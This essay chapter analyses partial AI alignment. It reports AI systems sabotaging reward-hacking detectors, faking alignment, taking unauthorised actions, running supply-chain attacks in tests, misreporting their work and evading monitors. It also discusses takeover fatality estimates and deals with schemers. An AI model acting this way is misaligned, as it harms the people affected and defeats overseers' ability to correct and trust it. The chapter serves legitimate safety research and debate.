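Developers don't usually train models on insecure code on purpose, but they sometimes accidentally reward cheating. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed those cheats.

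The model's scores on all the misalignment tests got sharply worse when it learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it to do badly on them. When researchers asked it to work on code for a tool that would detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned.

Two of the remedies were partial in different ways. Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat-like conversations but left it misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the misalignment was nearly gone. The other remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Apparently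 much of that misalignment had come from the model learning that it was the kind of system that breaks rules.

The first remedy shows that a fix can move a problem to where fewer people look. This is the danger Martin meant when he warned about techniques that make a system look aligned. The second remedy is good evidence that an incomplete fix can also remove most of a problem.

### Ten failures and their automated repair

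*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems could find such fixes themselves. The study covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

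A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps would score 53% on an ordinary average but 0% on this one. The same choice arises in deciding whether the attributes of a good outcome add up or multiply.

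The best score on each of the ten failures rose steadily over the run, partly because a record of the best result so far can never fall. More tellingly, the top methods also improved scores on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen, for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results from optimizing for just one benchmark did not generalize.

The repairs were far from complete, and some worked much better than others. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, who had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. On sycophancy, two runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29%. The methods may also have weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although each drop was within the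 margin of error.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. Its most successful method needed only about 2,400 examples. But the 65% came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had optimized for, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. The result shows that an AI can improve what the audit measures quickly and with little data, but the audit may or may not measure most of what matters for alignment.

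### How often models overstep

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

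| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8% therefore describes none of these models well. Zero cases in 44 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single decision to overstep may have led to several of the nine cases. A faulty prompt also contributed by leading agents in a number of runs to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

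AISI ran a second test entirely in simulation, again with filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. These figures count completed attacks, so some of the rise may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. When AISI stated more clearly what was in scope, Astra still attacked occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did, but when an automated reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes took that as approval.

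OpenAI reached the opposite ranking in its own tests, where Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for login credentials. Both rankings could be right if Astra behaves better in most tasks but worse in a difficult one with few restrictions. In that case, no single number can show which model is better aligned.

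Training seems to change these rates. After some of its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built simulations of the same situations. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate or understate how often they would act this way in a real one.

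### Why a rate is not yet an outcome

These rates don't measure how good or bad the resulting world would be, because that also depends on how much damage each failure does. Suppose an AI fails in 1% of its runs, failures are independent, and people use it 500 times. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. This AI will almost certainly ruin everything if one failure is enough to do so, but if each failure spoils only its own run, people lose 1% of the value on average.

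| Failure rate per run | Loss if harms add up | Chance of at least one failure in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 4.9% |

The last two columns show two outcome curves for the same AI. If harms add up, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% saves 9% of the value, ten times as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. If one failure is ruinous, the first cut raises the chance of no failure by less than one percentage point, and the second raises it by 60. In that case, halving the failure rate helps most when the rate starts at about 0.28%, where halving it raises the chance of no failure from 25% to 50%.

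If the remedy for reward hacking reduced the 12% sabotage rate by 75–90%, the rate would fall to between 1.2% and 3%. This is a large gain if each sabotage attempt does limited damage. But if a single successful sabotage could be fatal, the chance of getting through 500 attempts at a task without one would still be below 1%.

Real failures are unlikely to fit either column. Most do limited damage, and only a few could be ruinous. If 1% of runs fail and one failure in 10,000 is ruinous, 500 runs carry a 0.05% chance of a ruinous failure, but ten million runs would produce about ten. The number of runs therefore matters as much as the failure rate, and companies run popular models far more than 500 times.

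The risk also depends on whether failures are independent. If there is a 1% chance that training has left a flaw that makes every run fail, and no runs fail otherwise, the average failure rate is still 1%. But the chance of at least one failure in 500 runs is 1%, compared with 99.3% when failures are independent. If the flaw is present, all 500 runs fail together. Linked failures are therefore much better than independent ones if a single failure is ruinous, but much worse if people could have recovered from five scattered failures but not from 500 at once.

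Other safeguards may stop a failure before it does harm. If a monitor independently caught 99% of the failures in the 1% row, the chance that one got through would fall to 4.9%. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor can fail for the same reason as the model. One kind of monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation.

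### A partly aligned model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a model was aligned enough to release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

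GPT-6.1 was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to replace. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become less likely to give up before finishing a task but more likely to press on without asking. The persistence that helps a model get past a bug is harmful when the obstacle is a missing permission, and Jain said the right balance was hard to find. Much the same trait can therefore improve performance and worsen alignment.

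OpenAI treated alignment as a matter of degree. It kept offering GPT-6 Astra, which had its own failures, but rejected a successor that, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, did worse in two safety evaluations. The report doesn't name the evaluations or give scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard. The decision also doesn't show how much harm a release would have done. Rejecting the model protected customers from it, but several of the year's incidents happened while developers or evaluators were still testing.

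Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to its system card, the safety document published with a model, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the challenge grows with each model and the tests become more misleading. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes a steady score harder to trust.

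### Whether any of this carries over to stronger systems

Optimists think that incomplete methods already make models noticeably safer, and that developers can keep correcting the models as they improve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail many times and learn from it. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even without further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both men reached these views before the incidents of summer 2026.

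On the pessimistic reading, the failures that matter will appear only in systems people can no longer check. Leike told Transformer that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because present models aren't really superhuman. Methods for overseeing smarter systems have worked better than Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected, but he thinks a lot will break down once models are far beyond human abilities. Soares and Yudkowsky likewise doubt that good behaviour in weak AIs will last in strong ones.

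Even with present models, a good test result often fails to carry over to a new situation. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the Mythos 5 incident, partly because nobody had tested a task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. The revised notes to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The successful transfers also covered only small differences between models. The 4.7-fold increase in size started from models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, while the model it trained scores 158.

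The pessimistic reading doesn't follow from these gaps either. The attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Astra in AISI's simulation, but harmful behaviour fell from Mythos 5 to its successor in Anthropic's, which would be surprising if misalignment simply grew with capability. Greenblatt himself thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

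The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that companies need to make AI systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from technologies such as nuclear reactors. A remedy that removes 90% of failures makes a system ten times safer. Making it a million times safer would take six such remedies, each removing 90% of the failures left by the previous ones, and the remaining failures are likely to be the hardest to find.

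Evidence from present models might not have to apply to superintelligence itself if developers follow Leike's plan of relying on automated alignment researchers. The models that repaired the ten failures are an early version of such researchers, and they were only partly aligned. Chen and colleagues detected cheating by these models in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it consisted of rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of it produced a winning method. But the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and public benchmarks limited how much they could cheat without being caught. If a stronger model cheated equally often on work that nobody could check, the harm might be limited to the spoiled experiments, or one undetected flaw might pass into every later model.

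## What people might keep after a takeover by partly aligned AI

If AI systems seize power because safety work fell short, people might still survive in some form, keep control of Earth or even receive a share of the resources beyond it. The AIs might also build a civilisation that is valuable in itself. Some outcomes might be worse than extinction. The threshold model assigns all of these outcomes a value of zero. Partial alignment could make any of them more likely, depending on the goals it gives the AIs.

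In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people then alive and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He also counts people as dead if AIs copy their minds into computers, or rewire their brains, in ways they would not accept on reflection. The largest extinction risk in his estimate, at 15%, is industrial expansion, in which AIs build so much that they boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. AIs that actively want to kill or remake people add about 4 percentage points, and AIs that kill to win or keep power add about 5. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average.

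Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to take control without doing so. Safety work that leaves people better able to resist could therefore make a takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened.

### Why slight concern might be enough

The main reason to expect survivors is that the AIs would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, sacrificing well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment would mean giving up more than keeping people in shelters would, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, minds running on computers, might mean giving up about a trillionth.

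Christiano had made a similar argument in discussion with Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would collectively spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI's preferences have even a little of that variety, a tiny preference for or against people's survival would matter more than the resources it could gain by killing them. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He worried most about wars between AIs, where a few days' delay could make one side lose a large share of the total resources, and about AIs too weak to win safely without killing people.

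Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive could come from outside, for instance if the AIs expected to meet aliens who would pay for human survivors. But he sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, racing one another, or never get round to such a low priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and protects people from the AIs' industry.

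In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against the weaker claim that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy to let sunlight through to Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford the $77 does not give Arnault a reason to hand it over.

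This doesn't refute Greenblatt or Christiano, who agree that completely indifferent AIs would probably kill everyone. As Yudkowsky points out, an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So the dispute is about whether AIs would care at all, and what they would do if they cared slightly.

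### A toy allocation

Suppose an AI controls all resources. It gives a share s to people and uses the rest for its own projects, with a weight of 1% on people and 99% on the projects. If its utility is linear in resources, then

utility = 0.01 × s + 0.99 × (1 − s)

Whatever it moves from people to its projects raises the total, so people get nothing. If its utility is logarithmic in each share, then

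utility = 0.01 × ln(s) + 0.99 × ln(1 − s)

Suppose the AI's utility is 0.01 log(s) + 0.99 log(1 − s), where s is the share of resources it gives to people. The first resources it gives them are extremely valuable to it, because log(s) falls without limit as s approaches zero. Its utility is highest where 0.01/s = 0.99/(1 − s), so people get exactly 1%, which is an enormous amount if the universe is large.

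We can also look at cases in between. Suppose the value of a little more of either share x is proportional to x^(−ρ), where ρ measures how quickly returns diminish. The linear case has ρ = 0 and the logarithmic case has ρ = 1. People then get a share s for which

s / (1 − s) = (1/99)^(1/ρ)

| How quickly returns diminish (ρ) | Share that people get |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | nothing |
| 0.2 | about 1 part in 10 billion |
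| 0.5 | about 1 part in 10,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1% |
| 2 | about 9% |

With ρ = 0.2, people get less than a quarter of the share of sunlight that reaches Earth today. An AI that "cares 1% about people" could therefore leave them a rich civilisation or let them freeze, depending on ρ.

Caring about people's survival is also different from wanting them to have resources. One reader of Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each living person it kills, gains 10 units if people get a star, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. This AI would never give people a star. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all 8 billion people, as much as it could gain from 8 million stars, so the reader expects it to accept a small delay to spare them. But if the delay meant losing a billionth of the reachable galaxies, and this came to one galaxy with a hundred billion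 stars, the AI would kill everyone, because its loss from killing people is fixed while its loss from the delay grows with the size of the universe.

In reply to a similar objection, Greenblatt said he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian values probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But he agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't have this concern.

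### Caring in the right way

The toy allocation assumes that the AI cares about people as they are. Soares and Yudkowsky deny that partial alignment would usually take this form. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that partly loading human values into an AI is different from loading all of them with a low weight. An AI might get something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, and its plans might still have no place for flourishing people.

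Even if an AI wanted free people to get what they want, its other preferences might distort that wish. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI might similarly change people in ways it considers improvements. The wish is also ambiguous. An AI might grant every request without safeguards until someone asked for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. In that case, the logarithmic AI in the toy allocation would still set aside its 1%, but for nematodes.

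Soares agrees with his opponents that existing people would have a decent chance of enjoying their future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he doubts that people care about weaker creatures in this way. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understand friendship.

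Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are too confident that AIs won't be kind. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, care a little about creatures that have no power over us. Yudkowsky attributes this to several accidents of human history, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that having many separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own causes of kindness. AIs, for example, learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for acting kindly.

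He found one opposing argument more persuasive. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness is a disadvantage in that training, the AI may eventually learn to drop it. The tasks that developers reward therefore matter even if nobody is trying to teach kindness.

In the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?*, Martin relates the disagreement to his scale of alignment difficulty. At roughly levels 1 to 4, he expects misalignment to result from economic pressure and careless competition, which makes the AIs more likely to care about human welfare alongside other things. From level 5 on, they might not care about anything that people value. If he is right, failure is mildest in the worlds where alignment is easiest, and the AIs in the hardest worlds might have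 no existing concern for people that could be increased.

How much this matters depends on what one values. Soares and Yudkowsky think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale if people had to live on a billionth of the universe's resources. Greenblatt also expects a takeover to make the future much worse, and says that whether it kills 25% or 90% of people shouldn't change most people's plans much. But with 8 billion people alive, the difference is about 5 billion lives, which is enormous to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today.

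### Trading with a stronger power

AIs that don't care about people might still have selfish reasons to leave them alone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence choosing whether to trade with people or steal from them. If people can flee, stealing too much lowers the AI's future income. If they are trapped, it still takes only some of what they make, because they can threaten to produce just enough to live on.

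Suppose, for example, that the AI takes a share t of everything people produce, and that people respond by producing only a fraction 1 − t of their full output, meaning what they would produce if the AI took nothing. The AI then gets t × (1 − t) of full output. This is highest when the AI takes half of what people produce, which leaves the AI and people with a quarter of full output each.

But the AI could also use the land, sunlight and raw materials itself. If it could produce more than a quarter of people's full output that way, it would do better without them. Yudkowsky makes this point about comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, one country makes hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour, but trade still saves it one hour in 26 and saves the neighbour five in 50. The calculation assumes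 that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull loads after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

Matthew Barnett, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, expects laws and shared institutions to protect people. He argues that AIs that can own property and earn wages could buy what they want without the risks of a violent takeover, and people could live off their capital. The AIs might also respect existing property rights because newer models would one day make them obsolete too. Critics answered that people share a society with farm animals without treating them well. Barnett replied that animals can't sign contracts or take part in a legal system, and that society doesn't usually rob retired people, even though they have little physical power.

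The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks, because they have children, votes and much the same needs as everyone else. Still, Barnett is right that two parties can trade without sharing values. The rules protect people as long as enough of those with power benefit from them, and the best time to make use of that protection is before AIs can win a conflict.

### Paying AIs not to rebel

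Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* calls such deals a third line of defence, for when developers have failed to give an AI the right motives and can't be sure of catching it. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (AIs that conspire against their developers), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying misaligned AIs to cooperate and help prevent later takeovers. In his summary (Buck 2025, *Linkpost*), Shlegeris expects AIs that could take over to refuse, but weaker schemers might not have a better option.

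A deal with an AI costs less if the AI dislikes risk. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to get less value from each additional dollar, so that they prefer a modest, reliable income to a small chance of owning the world. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill think about 10 cents a day might be enough, but they give practical and moral reasons for paying more.

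The table shows our estimate of the single payment that an AI just cautious enough to take the $40 would accept instead of rebelling. We assume that its utility from x dollars is 1 − exp(−x/121.6), which approaches 1 as x grows. We also assume that a successful rebellion gives it practically unlimited resources, while a failed rebellion or a broken promise gives it nothing.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment needed if the AI fully trusts the promise | Payment needed if it thinks the chance of being paid is 90% |
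|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13 | $14 |
| 50% | $84 | $99 |
| 80% | $196 | $267 |
| 90% | $280 | no amount is enough |
| 99% | $560 | no amount is enough |

An AI with linear utility would demand half of everything to give up a 50% chance of taking over, while a risk-averse AI would accept much less. But once the AI's chance of a successful rebellion exceeds the probability it assigns to developers keeping their promise, offering more doesn't help. Forethought likewise accepts that the proposal doesn't work for AIs that are nearly certain to win. As AIs become more powerful, developers would have to become more trustworthy for the same deal to keep working.

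Earning an AI's trust in such an offer would be difficult. Companies regularly put AIs in fictional situations to test them, so an AI has reason to suspect that an offer is another test. It may also have no way to enforce a contract. Forethought argues that small payments help because competent AIs will know that people can easily afford them, and because developers can build a long record of paying. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon over promises about the distant future.

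Merely agreeing to negotiate could expose an AI as misaligned. The *Taxonomy* suggests telling aligned AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that taking part reveals little. Developers could also make every offer in money, so that an AI need not say what it wants. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, a reader suggested letting the AI think an offer over in a demonstrably private scratchpad. The same reader thought the case for deals was extremely strong for AIs whose utility has a limit or rises more and more slowly as they gain resources, because people could satisfy them with a tiny fraction of the future's resources.

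Some AIs may want things that are even easier to provide. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from a grader. Developers could grant the score as long as they didn't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Refusing would give the AI a needless reason to work against them.

Risk aversion also has drawbacks. An AI that works only for pay will work only as well as its employers can measure, which is a serious limitation in alignment research. Outsiders could also bribe or manipulate it. And if payments merely persuade an AI to wait, it may rebel later with a better chance of success. One reader worried that people would lose the warning that a failed rebellion provides. Forethought replied that paying AIs for convincing evidence of misalignment could provide a similar warning without the damage.

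It is also unclear whether training can produce the right kind of caution. Developers can safely train models only with small stakes, and *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* considers whether the resulting risk aversion would persist when the world is at stake. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested twelve versions of a written character description designed to make models risk-averse. The training also made models more likely to prefer short-term rewards, and the paper warns against relying on it as a safeguard until researchers understand such side effects better.

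### Whether an AI civilisation would have value of its own

Even if people got nothing, the AIs themselves might have good lives. In 2018 Christiano asked when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, and distinguished AIs that share our preferences from AIs that want different things but whose flourishing we might still welcome. He rejected the view that we should be happy with whatever our AI descendants choose, because an AI could have goals as empty as making paperclips. He was very uncertain, but guessed that AIs of the second kind might recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI.

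If so, alignment work is worth less than the threshold model implies. In the earlier example, the third unit of effort was worth 30 points when failure had no value. If failure is worth a quarter of success on average, that unit is worth 22.5 points. Christiano's question also suggests another kind of safety work, finding out which AIs would make good successors and steering towards those in case alignment fails.

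Barnett goes further and argues that alignment itself might do little moral good or even cause harm. Aligned AIs would make their owners vastly richer, and people mostly spend money on themselves. In the American household budget he cites, only 3.1% of spending goes to gifts and charity. Most people also keep eating meat even though they dislike animal suffering. If AIs could suffer, and if their suffering made them more productive, their owners might accept it just as meat eaters accept the suffering of animals.

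One critic replied that people's selfish wants would be easy to satisfy in a much richer world, so they would eventually use most of their resources for moral aims. Barnett pointed out that people today are far richer than their ancestors but not obviously more generous. Neither argument settles what would happen after another million years of growth.

Barnett's evidence covers only the human side of the comparison. If people devoted just 3% of their resources to morally valuable ends, an AI civilisation with the same resources would have to devote about 3% to do as well. Many AIs might not devote even that much. Soares and Yudkowsky describe one that isn't conscious and spends its resources on a strange form of curiosity, so nobody would enjoy what it learned. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they too are wary of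 prejudice against AIs, but expect a rush to superintelligence to ruin the hopes of people who want a future with many kinds of minds.

How well people fare after a takeover may not match how good the future is overall. AIs might kill everyone and go on to have wonderful lives, or keep people in comfort and fill the rest of the universe with nothing of value. Someone who values all conscious beings equally could prefer the first outcome, though few of the people affected would accept that.

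### When a near miss is worse than a complete miss

Some outcomes may be worse than an empty universe, such as Gloor's near misses, in which an AI creates many beings that can suffer and a small mistake makes their lives terrible. Soares and Yudkowsky describe two ways this could happen. An AI might build people a small world and satisfy all of their apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance. Or it might put copies of human minds in a simulation and leave them alone there, until whoever first learned to control the simulation became a dictator for as long as the stars last. In both cases the AI has to care about people to some extent, because an indifferent AI wouldn't create either world.

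A mistake as small as a wrong sign can train an AI to do what people want it to avoid. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings when a bug reversed the reward. A second reversal kept the text fluent. The model quickly learned to write sexually explicit text, because the raters had instructions to give such text very low scores. The better a reward describes what people want, the better its reverse describes what they want to avoid. The researchers could fix the bug and start again, but that would be impossible with an AI that had already taken power.

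Threats could also make a takeover lead to outcomes worse than death. A rival can pressure an AI that cares about people by threatening to hurt them, whereas such threats would have no effect on a paperclip maximiser. Greenblatt mentions this risk, though he considers active motives to harm people unlikely. He also expects universes shaped by odd goals about people to be much less bad than ones an AI had optimised for suffering.

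Complete failures could also involve suffering, because an indifferent AI might run simulations of minds that suffer. Nobody has good evidence about which failures would contain more suffering. But we can calculate how bad near misses would have to be for more alignment work to do harm overall. Suppose success is worth 1, a complete failure 0 and a near miss −n, and that for every success a project adds, it also turns k complete failures into near misses. The project does harm overall if n × k is greater than 1. If it adds one near miss for every ten successes, a near miss would have to be more than ten times as bad as success is good. People who give suffering special weight may well think near misses are that bad.

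Gloor's answer is the fail-safe work described earlier, such as giving an AI a backup goal. Yudkowsky has suggested a related principle, that an AI's design should differ enough from any that would produce a fate worse than death that no single error could cause one. A system built for limited tasks would fit this principle better than one with a complete account of human values, because if an error reversed the sign of its goals, it would have less information about human values to act against.

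Another proposal, surrogate goals, aims to reduce the harm from threats used to extort an AI. Developers would give the AI an aversion to something harmless, such as a particular metal shape, and make it respond to threats to create that shape as it would to threats against people. An extortionist could then threaten to make the shape, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. For this to work, the AI would have to keep the aversion as it changed itself, and extortionists would have to find threatening to make the shape as useful as threatening people.

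These arguments are reasons to doubt that more alignment is always better, but they apply much more to some kinds of alignment than to others. Teaching an AI what people value gives it goals about people before developers know that those goals are right. Making it easier to correct, more averse to risk or content with less doesn't require such goals, so there are fewer goals that a mistake could make harmful to people. Gloor's worry about AIs that are too easily satisfied still applies to making an AI content with less, because its spare resources could end up being used for simulations. Developers who expect to fall short of full alignment have reason to work first on making AI correctable and cautious, and to add goals about people's lives only when they can check what an error would do.

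## What a slower loss of control is worth

Safety work that cannot prevent a loss of control may still postpone it. People then spend more years in a world they run and have more time to find a way to keep control for good. The extra years are worth a lot if losing control would kill people, even if no such solution exists, but the extra time to search matters only if people might find one.

### Gradual loss and sudden takeover

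Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes an AI catastrophe in two parts. He thought this more likely than the familiar picture, in which a powerful system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the "whimper", machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which slowly leads to catastrophe. In the "bang", training produces influence-seeking patterns of behaviour that grow until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down, so a slow decline can still end abruptly.

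Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. They use "alignment" broadly, to mean how far any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. They think present societies are fairly well aligned, partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and partly because societies can't run without people. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. States likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can listen to them less.

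If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Fixing a problem in one area could also cause harm in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

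Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may be richer than today but steadily lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to afford food, land and energy. Relative disempowerment could look like success, with fast growth and efficient public services. In their simplified model, wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete, so falling wages, the most obvious warning sign, would appear late.

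People could lose control this way without any AI being misaligned in the usual sense. Every system could do what its users ask while people as a whole lose their influence. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the same point about what they call systemic risks. Solving the technical problem of alignment in time might therefore not prevent a gradual loss of control. According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

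Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a sudden collapse from which it can't recover. Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content and mass surveillance have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response.

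Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Delay may be worth more in her scenario than in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because societies could use the time to repair their power grids and institutions before anything triggers a collapse.

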